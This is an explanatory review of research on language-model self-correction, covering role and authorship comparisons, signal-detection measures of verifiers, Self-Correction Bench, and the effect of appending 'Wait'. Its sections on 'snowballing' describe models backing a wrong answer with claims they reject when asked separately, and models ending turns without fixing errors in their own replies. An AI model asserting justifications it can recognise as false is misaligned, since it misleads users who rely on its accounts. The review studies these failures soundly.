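# Why language models catch errors in given answers more readily than in their own: the evidence

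## What is compared when a model checks an answer

Developers increasingly use large language models to check answers, often ones that the same model wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example of how uneven this checking can be. The question is what 1 + 1 equals. When the words "The answer is 3" appear in the user's message, the model replies that this is not correct and that the answer is 2. When the same words appear in the model's own reply, it ends its turn without correcting the error, even though it can do the arithmetic.

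An *own error* is a mistake in the model's own reply or reasoning, whether the model produced it or an experimenter put it there. An *external error* is a mistake presented to the model as coming from outside, for instance in a user's message. Researchers have measured the gap in how readily models catch the two in many settings, and their results conflict, partly because the research questions are often unclear. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues' survey of work on self-correction, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that many studies never define their research question in detail, and that some pursue two different questions without distinguishing them.

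### One text, divided by roles

A language model receives a chat as a single text. Software called a chat template joins the messages into what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "a single flat token sequence", where a token is a word or a piece of one. The template puts a marker before each message to give its *role*: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. Many templates add a tool role for the output of software that the model has called. The template ends the text with a marker that opens an assistant message. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that closes the message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* warns that without the opening marker, a model may continue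 the user's message instead of answering it.

The same guide describes prefilling, in which the programmer writes the first words of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. An experimenter can use prefilling to plant an error in a model's reply. No marker separates the prefilled words from the words the model generated.

A model writes its reply from start to finish, so what it has already written shapes the rest. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review hardware designs written in Verilog, asking for the verdict first and the reason second. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation, leaving the original verdict unchanged. On three of the models, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. An instruction to trace the logic step by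 step did not help when the verdict still came first.

Training also treats the roles differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers who fine-tune a model for chat commonly count only the assistant's words when they compute the training error. The model therefore learns to write the assistant's text, using the rest only as context.

Researchers can measure whether a model registers the role label internally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same texts in assistant, user and system messages and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models (models anyone can download). In 13 of them, the internal state for the assistant version was clearly distinct from the other two. Only seven of the 13 could also answer correctly when asked who had written the message. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered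 "you" with probability 0.77 for text in the assistant role and at most 0.07 for text in the other roles. In six of these models, the researchers then overwrote a few components of the internal state with the values the same text had produced as a user message, and the models no longer recognised the text as their own. The texts did not have to come from the model, so these models were recognising the label. The assistant version was not distinct in the other twelve models, so any effect of roles on checking may vary a good deal between models.

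### Four comparisons under one name

The 1 + 1 example is a *role comparison*, in which the wording of the error stays the same and only the label around it changes. If the model corrects the error under one label but not the other, lack of knowledge cannot be the reason. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) does the same with the claim that 5 × 16 = 96, using five conditions that differ only in the role tag. Experiments in which coding and computer-use agents rate an action presented either as their own or as someone else's are also role comparisons. A role comparison cannot show that a model favours what it actually wrote. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role, and adds that role and position in the conversation always change together in such a design.

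An *authorship comparison* contrasts a model's real mistakes with those of other models. The reviewer may see both in the same format, in a fresh session, with no hint of who wrote what, but the errors differ in subject, difficulty and how plausible they look. A *verifier* is a model that judges whether a given answer is right. The evidence comes from tests of who should review a model's work and from a study in which thirty-seven models check their own and each other's solutions. The study also measures how much a verifier improves the final answers (its "verifier gain").

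A *timing comparison* compares a model's estimate of its chance of success before it starts a task with its judgement of the result after it finishes, so it doesn't require a second author. The estimate depends on what the model can predict about its own abilities, because there is no work to check for errors until the task is done. The evidence comes from experiments that ask coding agents for a probability of success before, during and after a task.

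The oldest of the four comparisons is the *task comparison*, between producing an answer and checking one. Kamoi and colleagues say that most self-correction methods rest on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Early tests of models searching for mistakes in their own reasoning are relevant to this hypothesis, as is work that trains a model to grade itself. The survey also warns that if the first answer comes from a careless prompt and the revision from a careful one, the revision will look like successful checking, although a careful prompt might have produced the better answer at once. Kamoi and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the best first answer the model can give with the same resources. They also reject experiments that use the correct answers to guide the revision, since no one has those in practice.

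The result of one of the four comparisons doesn't determine the result of any other. For example, a model could fail to correct an error planted in its own reply, but in a fresh session judge its own real mistakes as well as it judges anyone else's.

### Measuring a verifier

*Detection* is noticing that something is wrong, *localisation* is finding where, and *correction* is fixing it. A model can do one without the next. Tsui measured correction by scoring whether the model reached the right final answer. Mahmud measured detection, then had other models audit the reasons that reviewers gave for flagging a faulty design. Overall, the twelve reviewers named the real defect in 94% of their detections. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explaining only 41%.

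A verifier can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (This is called the false positive rate in papers that count "correct" as the positive verdict.) The *false alarm rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. Reporting only one of these rates can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed fewer of the faulty designs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%) but rejected far more of the correct ones (58.8% against 1.8%).

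The following numbers are invented. A model reviews 100 wrong and 100 right answers of its own, and then as many from other models.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 60% | 5% | 67.5% | 1.39 |
| Others' work | 70 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 30% | 35% | 67.5% | 0.91 |

The model catches far more errors in others' work than in its own. However, its overall accuracy is the same in both rows, and according to the last column it separates right from wrong better in its own work. A paper that reported only the errors caught would wrongly conclude that the model can't detect its own.

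That column, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Suppose that each answer raises some amount of suspicion in the verifier, and that the verifier flags every answer whose suspicion passes a threshold. Right answers form one bell curve along this scale and wrong answers form another, higher up. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, also called sensitivity. The position of the threshold is the *criterion*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formula

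d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where a hit is here the flagging of a wrong answer, and z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share lies, so that z(0.5) is 0. For the model's own work this gives −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39, and for the work of others 0.52 − (−0.39) = 0.91. If the model lowered its threshold for its own work until it flagged 35 of the 100 right answers there as well, it would catch about 84 of the 100 wrong ones. The low catch rate in the first row thus reflects reluctance to flag, and a change of instructions might shift that.

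Real models can score almost the same despite having opposite habits. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached similar balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. The criterion and d′ also move largely independently. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14.

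The wording of a prompt can change either one. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), verifiers looked for steps that the researchers had removed from chains of reasoning. They caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases, so the improvement was a gain in sensitivity. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.3.

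The formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide, which is doubtful for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the full theory to three small models and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. If suspicion varied about 1.6 times as much among wrong answers as among right ones, a verifier with one level of skill could produce both rows of the invented table just by moving its threshold. In Cacioli's data the right answers varied more, which would enlarge the difference in skill instead, though that study used the probability a model gave to its own answer rather than a verdict. A d′ from one pair of rates is therefore rough, and the two rates should be reported with it.

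When a verifier gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers can evaluate it without choosing a threshold. *Discrimination*, usually reported as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. A model that is right 70 times in 100 and always states "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers get the same score. If it instead stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be poorly calibrated because none of the answers rated 98% would be right.

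### Natural errors and planted errors

Authorship comparisons also face the *selection problem*, which is separate from the issue of thresholds. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will write Sydney, and it will approve that answer whether it came from itself or someone else, because the gap in knowledge that caused the mistake also prevents the model from recognising it. While writing, a model is more likely to avoid mistakes it can recognise, so those that remain are partly ones its knowledge cannot expose. Other models have different gaps, and their mistakes have not been selected in this way. A verifier that ignores authorship could therefore still do worse on its own errors.

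Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a filter in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 more answers to each question from the same model and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. All four types of detection method they tested did worse on the repeated errors. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its own answers to science questions were true, its AUROC was 0.76 for the varying errors and 0.63 for the repeated ones. For a classifier trained on the model's internal states, the figures were 0.92 and 0.79. Every answer in these tests was the model's own, so a bias towards its own answers cannot explain the drop.

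Repeated errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Adding signals from a second model that read the answers brought the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.79 back up to 0.87. These results are a reason to use a different model as the reviewer, even if models don't favor their own work. The detection tests covered models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and school science, and the results may not hold for much larger models or long tasks.

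Planted errors avoid the selection problem. The experimenter writes a mistake into a solution and shows it to the model twice, once as the model's own answer and once as a user's. If the model catches the mistake in one case, it had the knowledge needed to catch it in the other. Natural errors don't allow this inference. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. For the rest, we can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't use it.

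Mahmud's evidence suggests that planted errors can be considerably less realistic than real ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, the twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults, which other language models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 faults that consisted of a single altered operator. False alarm rates were similar, at 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that an altered operator is one visible token, while a real fault sits in code that a model generated to look right. A study of database queries, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), found a similar pattern. Checks by a language model held back 70% to 90% of the planted errors, whereas the overall score held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. This contrast is less clear than Mahmud's, because the system also held back a third or more of the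 answers that nobody had altered. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested 100 errors planted in research papers, acknowledges that such errors may not resemble those in real papers, and it did not measure false alarms.

Experimenters can make planted errors more like a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a generator of faulty multiplication steps, whose output the researchers compared with 100 calculations that their model had got wrong unaided. The generator reproduced nearly all of the model's own wrong steps, many of them frequently. Training on these planted errors still failed to teach the model to correct itself, so a result with planted errors may not hold for natural ones, even when the two are closely matched in form.

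## Early tests of models finding their own mistakes

The early experiments mostly compared writing with checking, by testing whether a model can recognise mistakes that it failed to avoid while writing. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) saw reasons to expect either result. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but a model that understood a flaw could perhaps have avoided it.

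### Criticising one's own summaries

The OpenAI team trained five models of differing capability to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. In one example, a story about a quiet king ends by naming him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The team trained each model on all the tasks together, so anything it had learned that helped it write summaries was also available when it critiqued them.

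To compare generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale, the team measured how much each kind of checking improved the summaries. For generating, they measured the quality of a single summary. For discriminating, the model wrote two summaries and used its own yes-or-no score to choose one. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the flaws were, and the team kept the summary with the less serious ones. Even a perfect judge choosing between two summaries would win only 75% of comparisons with a random pick from the same pair, because half the time both are the same summary, which counts as a tie, or half a win.

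Discriminating and critiquing both beat plain generation, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The models therefore had some usable information about the flaws in their own work. On summaries, discriminating beat critiquing, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models probably had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. Discriminating also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. The comparison isn't quite even, because people discarded the invalid critiques but nobody corrected the yes-or-no scores.

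Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had less to criticise. Labellers found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models'. The trend was less clear on the synthetic tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. The models had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so the helpfulness ratings don't measure the false alarm rate.

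Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When someone had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, labellers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, but rewriting a summary several times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well.

These models had learned to criticize from human examples. Other work from 2022 had models estimate probabilities instead: P(True), the probability that an answer already written is correct, and P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question it has not yet attempted. The 2023 experiments used general chat models and gave them only a prompt.

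### Defending a wrong first answer

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it said that 13 does not divide 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *hallucination snowballing* for cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with a false claim that it can recognise as false when asked separately.

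"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (2023) tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT got 60% of them wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. The models justified their wrong answers with a false factor, senator or flight. When each model was asked about its own false claims in a fresh session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

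These averages combine very different rates. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flights and about two thirds of its false claims about senators, but only 37% of its false factors. GPT-4 recognised 94% of its invented flights, 74% of its false claims about senators and 93% of its false factors. The researchers report no rate for true claims. Every number in the prime questions was in fact prime, so a model that always answered "no" when asked about a factor would have scored 100%. ChatGPT's 37% shows that it didn't habitually answer "no" on primes, but the figures can't show whether GPT-4 recognised its errors or just tended to say "no".

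The *commitment explanation* accounts for snowballing in two steps. First, the model answers too early. In these tests, the first token was "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 98% for ChatGPT. According to theoretical work that Zhang and colleagues cite, a model of this type cannot reliably test whether a large number is prime or search a network of flights in the computation for a single token, so some early answers will be wrong. Second, because training rewards continuations that fit the preceding text, the model goes on to justify its wrong answer, which it can only do with a false justification.

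Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, which puts the working before the answer, cut the errors to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. The commitment explanation predicts this, but step-by-step working also gives a model more computation before it answers, which would help even if models had no pull towards consistency. Snowballing also continued inside the working. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them it had made a false claim that it could reject separately. Choosing words more randomly did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggested training on text in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission and a correct solution. A later experiment tried something similar by adding "Wait" to the model's reply.

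*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing without assuming that the model is committed to its earlier answer. In this account, a false statement in the text strengthens the model's association with related false outcomes, whether the statement is the model's own earlier answer or a false premise in the question. We can't tell from the 2023 experiment which explanation is right, because the wrong answer always came from the model. The separate check also made several changes at once, removing the earlier answer, moving the claim into the user's message and replacing a hard question with a narrow one.

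Snowballing has not disappeared with scale, at least among small models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tracked the factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely right after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the model had at least some knowledge of the topic, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The larger models did not necessarily make more errors, because the ratio also rises if errors after supported claims become rarer. The results also don't prove that one false claim causes the next, since a model may be less accurate on some parts of a topic than on others.

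### Revising without new information

If a model can often recognise its own false claims, asking it to review its answer should help. Several papers from 2023 reported large gains from this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) showed that the gains depended on information the model would not normally have.

Huang and colleagues had the model answer a question, prompted it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and then asked it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. Earlier studies had used the correct answers to stop this loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without the correct answers. In the version without them, called *intrinsic self-correction*, the model revises with no new information from outside. The table gives the percentage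 of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After two intrinsic rounds | With correct answers known | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After two intrinsic rounds | With correct answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
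| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | – | 84.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | – | 64.0 | 36.5 | – |

A short formula shows why knowing the correct answers matters so much. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *s*.

Stopping the loop at every right answer sets *s*, the share of right answers the model changes to wrong ones, to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. In practice, a good model's accuracy depends more on *s* than on the share of mistakes it repairs, because it has many more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K. Even if it had repaired half of its mistakes, changing 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain.

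In multiple-choice tests, using the correct answers to tell a model that it chose wrongly also helps by ruling out an option. With five options, two different random guesses among the remaining four would correct half of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA with this feedback, so most of that gain may not require any understanding of the mistake.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 75% of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. The prompt may be partly responsible for the wrong changes, since "find problems" implies that there are some and so, in signal detection terms, lowers the threshold for flagging an answer. The team therefore also tried prompts that did not imply an error. With "Verify whether your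 answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop is a single question in a sample of 200. For that model, then, the experiments show that intrinsic self-correction brought no gain, but they are little evidence that it did harm. With every prompt, Llama 2 lost at least 20 points after two rounds.

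In the same paper, Huang and colleagues found two other sources of inflated gains. One was a weak first prompt. An earlier study had asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts without clearly saying that all of them had to appear, and self-correction had then raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When they stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 82% and self-correction lowered this to 75%. The other source was extra computation. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

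These results concern reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that self-correction had worked for style and safety, where a model can judge its answer more accurately.

### Finding an error and repairing it

A failed revision could mean that the model missed the mistake, or that it saw the mistake and couldn't fix it. In November 2023, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's model PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. For most of the puzzles, people marked the first wrong step, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically but drops one of them at the fourth step.

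Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 was correct 52.9% of the time overall, GPT-4-Turbo 48.3%, PaLM 2 24.7%, Gemini Pro 16.1% and GPT-3.5 14.8%. Even detecting that a final answer was wrong was hard. Because 85% of the answers were wrong, rejecting every answer would have scored 78 on the paper's measure of detection. Two thirds of the combinations of model, prompt and puzzle scored lower.

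Asking about each step separately raised the share of mistakes found, but also the number of false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each question gives the model another chance to flag an error. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, for example, it would reject about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

Only PaLM 2 was judging its own solutions. The other four models were judging PaLM 2's solutions and also struggled, so finding reasoning errors was hard for the models of 2023 whether the errors were their own or another model's. PaLM 2 did better than GPT-3.5 and worse than GPT-4 on these solutions, but those differences may just reflect the models' abilities.

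For the repair test, the researchers cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the marked mistake. The model wrote that step again, up to eight times if it kept producing the same one, and then continued to a new answer. This corrected between 18% (arithmetic and bracket matching) and 44% (tracking objects) of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Cutting at a random step instead corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing where the mistake was helped well beyond the effect of a second try.

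PaLM 2 was not told that it had made a mistake, although the paper's title says that models can correct errors "given the error location". The software removed the faulty step, and the model solved the rest of the problem again. The commitment explanation would predict that this works, because the text no longer contains a wrong step for the model to stay consistent with.

Even with the true locations of mistakes, the method made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. On the object-tracking puzzles, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. By the formula above, it helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. When they simulated less reliable locators, the locator had to find the right step about 60% to 70%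 of the time for the method to help on most of the puzzles. A small model, tested on each puzzle after being trained to find mistakes in the other four, beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its best score was 38%.

Later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution along with a correct reference solution, and the models still had trouble locating the error. As in the earlier work, the models had not made these errors themselves.

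Kamoi and colleagues brought the evidence together in June 2024. They found wide agreement that models can improve an answer when they receive reliable feedback, and located the bottleneck in producing that feedback. No major study they reviewed had shown a prompted model correcting its own answers in general tasks under fair conditions. The survey identified three situations in which self-correction does work:

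- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A list of politicians born in New York can be checked one name at a time, and a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 can be checked by calculating it.
- A reliable outside source supplies the feedback, for example a program that runs the code or a search engine.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or to revise, usually on a large set of examples. Many of the training sets contained more than 100,000.

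A section added later to the survey covers o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) to try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes while working. The negative results of 2023 came from prompted models without such training, so new tests are needed to show whether they also hold for reasoning models. The survey reports that o1 did better on difficult maths, science and programming problems, but this doesn't show how many of its own mistakes it caught, since a model can also improve by making fewer.

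### Correcting errors without detecting them

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured detection, localisation and correction separately in older chat models. Li collected each model's own wrong solutions to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and tested the model on those. "With hint" means the model also received its own guess about where the mistake was.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected in one check | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
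|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Li attributes the very large gap in detection between GPT-3.5 and Claude to differences between the models' architectures. But the detection test included only wrong solutions, so it gives no false alarm rate (how often a model objects to a correct solution), and Claude may only have been more reluctant to object. If the false alarm rates were 1% for Claude and 50% for GPT-3.5, Claude would be slightly better at telling wrong solutions from correct ones (a d′ of 1.05 against 0.90). These rates are invented, but nothing in the paper rules them out.

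Li's paper does not score localisation separately either. The only evidence about it is indirect and comes from hints, which lowered the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li states that hints hurt all models, but the paper's results show DeepSeek rising from 5 corrections to 8. True locations had helped PaLM 2 in 2023, so poor guesses at the location may explain the harm. The procedures also differed, because Li's models could still see the whole faulty solution.

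The strongest model in the test, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its mistakes. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic mistakes. This resembles the selection problem, in which the mistakes that remain are those the model is least able to recognise. The evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes, the confidence interval for the share it corrected (6% to 35%) overlaps those of the other two models, and each model classified its own errors.

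Claude detected 15 of its 148 mistakes and corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 solutions it had not flagged. This is possible because a model asked to check each step and give a final answer can solve the problem again. If the original mistake was a slip, the new calculation may produce the right final answer even if the model never judged the old one wrong.

The test's format may also have widened the gap. Li's detection prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, an order that lowered accuracy when Mahmud tested it on hardware designs. The correction prompt let the model work first. Claude may therefore have been able to notice more of its mistakes than the 10% measured.

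Repeated solving could explain most of the improvement over three rounds. If each round independently had the same chance of success as the single check, three rounds would correct 61% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 64% of Claude's, compared with the measured 68% and 61%. The same calculation gives 42% for DeepSeek, which corrected only 20%. Its mistakes apparently tended to recur, like the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found hardest to detect.

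Solving a problem again can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, but Li's test included only wrong answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of them in a single check. It had initially solved 332 of the 500 problems correctly, so its overall accuracy would have fallen if the same check had changed more than 45 of those right answers (about 14%) to wrong ones.

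## The same error placed in the model's reply or in the user's message

The 2023 work on snowballing could not show whether a model builds on a false statement because it is in the model's own reply, or would do so wherever the statement appeared in the text. Self-Correction Bench, the source of the 1 + 1 example, separates these possibilities by putting the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. Tsui first published it in July 2025 and later added experiments on the models' internal states.

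### Two conditions and three sets of errors

In the own-error condition, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui prefills the model's reply with a wrong answer. The model can then write more or end its turn, but ending the turn counts as a failure. In the external condition, the user's message contains the question followed by the same wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. Neither condition includes a request to check anything.

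The errors come from three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems from GSM8K. GPT-4.1 rewrote each correct solution to include a mistake in one step that led to a wrong answer. The mistake could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in carrying out a good plan. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that a language model produced itself. In one problem, five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent sit around a table, with members of each party sitting together. The solution correctly finds two ways to arrange the three groups, but it counts 60 orders for the five members of each party instead of 120, so it arrives at 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

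Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without long reasoning, including models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Four were Qwen3 models, which can reason at length or answer directly, so Tsui switched their reasoning off. Each model could write up to 1,024 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether it reached the right final answer. Gemini and two other judges all agreed on 95% of a sample of 238 responses.

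Quadrupling the length limit on PRM800K-SC changed little for most models, but DeepSeek-V3's success rate on external errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, while its success rate on its own errors rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%. The shorter limit had therefore made the gap between the two look smaller.

Only the final answer counts, so a model can succeed in the external condition by solving the question from scratch, without noticing the user's mistake. In the own-error condition, it has to contradict an answer already in its reply. The gap between the conditions therefore reflects more than a difference in noticing errors.

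### The blind-spot formula

Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as the proportional fall in success when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success on own errors ÷ success on external errors).

One of the models in the paper reached the right answer for 36.3% of errors in its own reply and 55.6% of errors in the user's message on GSM8K-SC. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363 ÷ 0.556 = 0.347. A value of 0 means the position of the error made no difference, 1 means the model corrected none of the errors in its own reply, and a negative value means it did better on those errors than on the ones in the user's message. If a model corrects no errors in either position, the formula would divide by zero, so Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

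Dividing by the external success rate is meant to remove differences in knowledge. A model that cannot do the problem fails in both conditions, which does not by itself count as a blind spot. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of external errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 89%. On GSM8K-SC, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% and 65.5%, which gives 33%. Yet moving the error into the model's own reply lowered Claude's success rate by about 32 percentage points and Llama's by only about 16, so the two success rates are more informative than the ratio alone.

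### How large the gap is

Across the 14 models and three datasets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of problems where the models reached the right answer. For the last three columns, Tsui added a single word after the wrong answer in the model's reply and let the model continue from there.

| Dataset | External error | Own error | Own error, then "Wait" | Own error, then "But" | Own error, then "However" |
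|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 43.8% |

When the false solution was in the user's message (the external column), the models still answered 88% of the school maths problems correctly. A false statement in the text was therefore usually not enough to make them answer wrongly, at least on problems this easy. This counts against explaining snowballing purely by associations between false statements, and it fits the commitment explanation better.

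Results varied widely between models. On trivial questions such as 1 + 1, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected 0.4%. Scout did much worse on the longer solutions in GSM8K-SC, where it corrected only 24% of the errors in its own reply. Tsui found moderate positive correlations between the models' blind spots on different datasets and took them as a sign of a general limitation.

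Most companies that sell access to closed models do not allow prefilling, so Tsui could test only two closed models, both from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Haiku's blind spot was 16% on the trivial questions and 79% on PRM800K-SC. Sonnet's, by contrast, was largest, at 57%, on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of external errors and 42.7% of its own errors. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

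The gap also appears outside mathematics. Tsui gave four of the open models wrong puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues had collected from PaLM 2, and found an average blind spot of 62.8%. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 99.6% of the object-tracking puzzles when the wrong solution was in the user's message, but only 9.6% when it was in the model's own reply.

### What adding "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On the trivial questions, the models did slightly better on errors in their own replies followed by "Wait" than on errors in the user's message. The models received no retraining and no new information about the problem. For planted errors, a lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the gap, since the models could produce the right answer once "Wait" was added to the same reply.

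"Wait" could help in at least two ways. It keeps the model from ending its turn right after the wrong answer, and it starts the kind of sentence people write when they notice a problem. "But" and "However" do the same to some degree, though they were clearly less effective on GSM8K-SC. These results don't show how much a neutral continuation would have helped.

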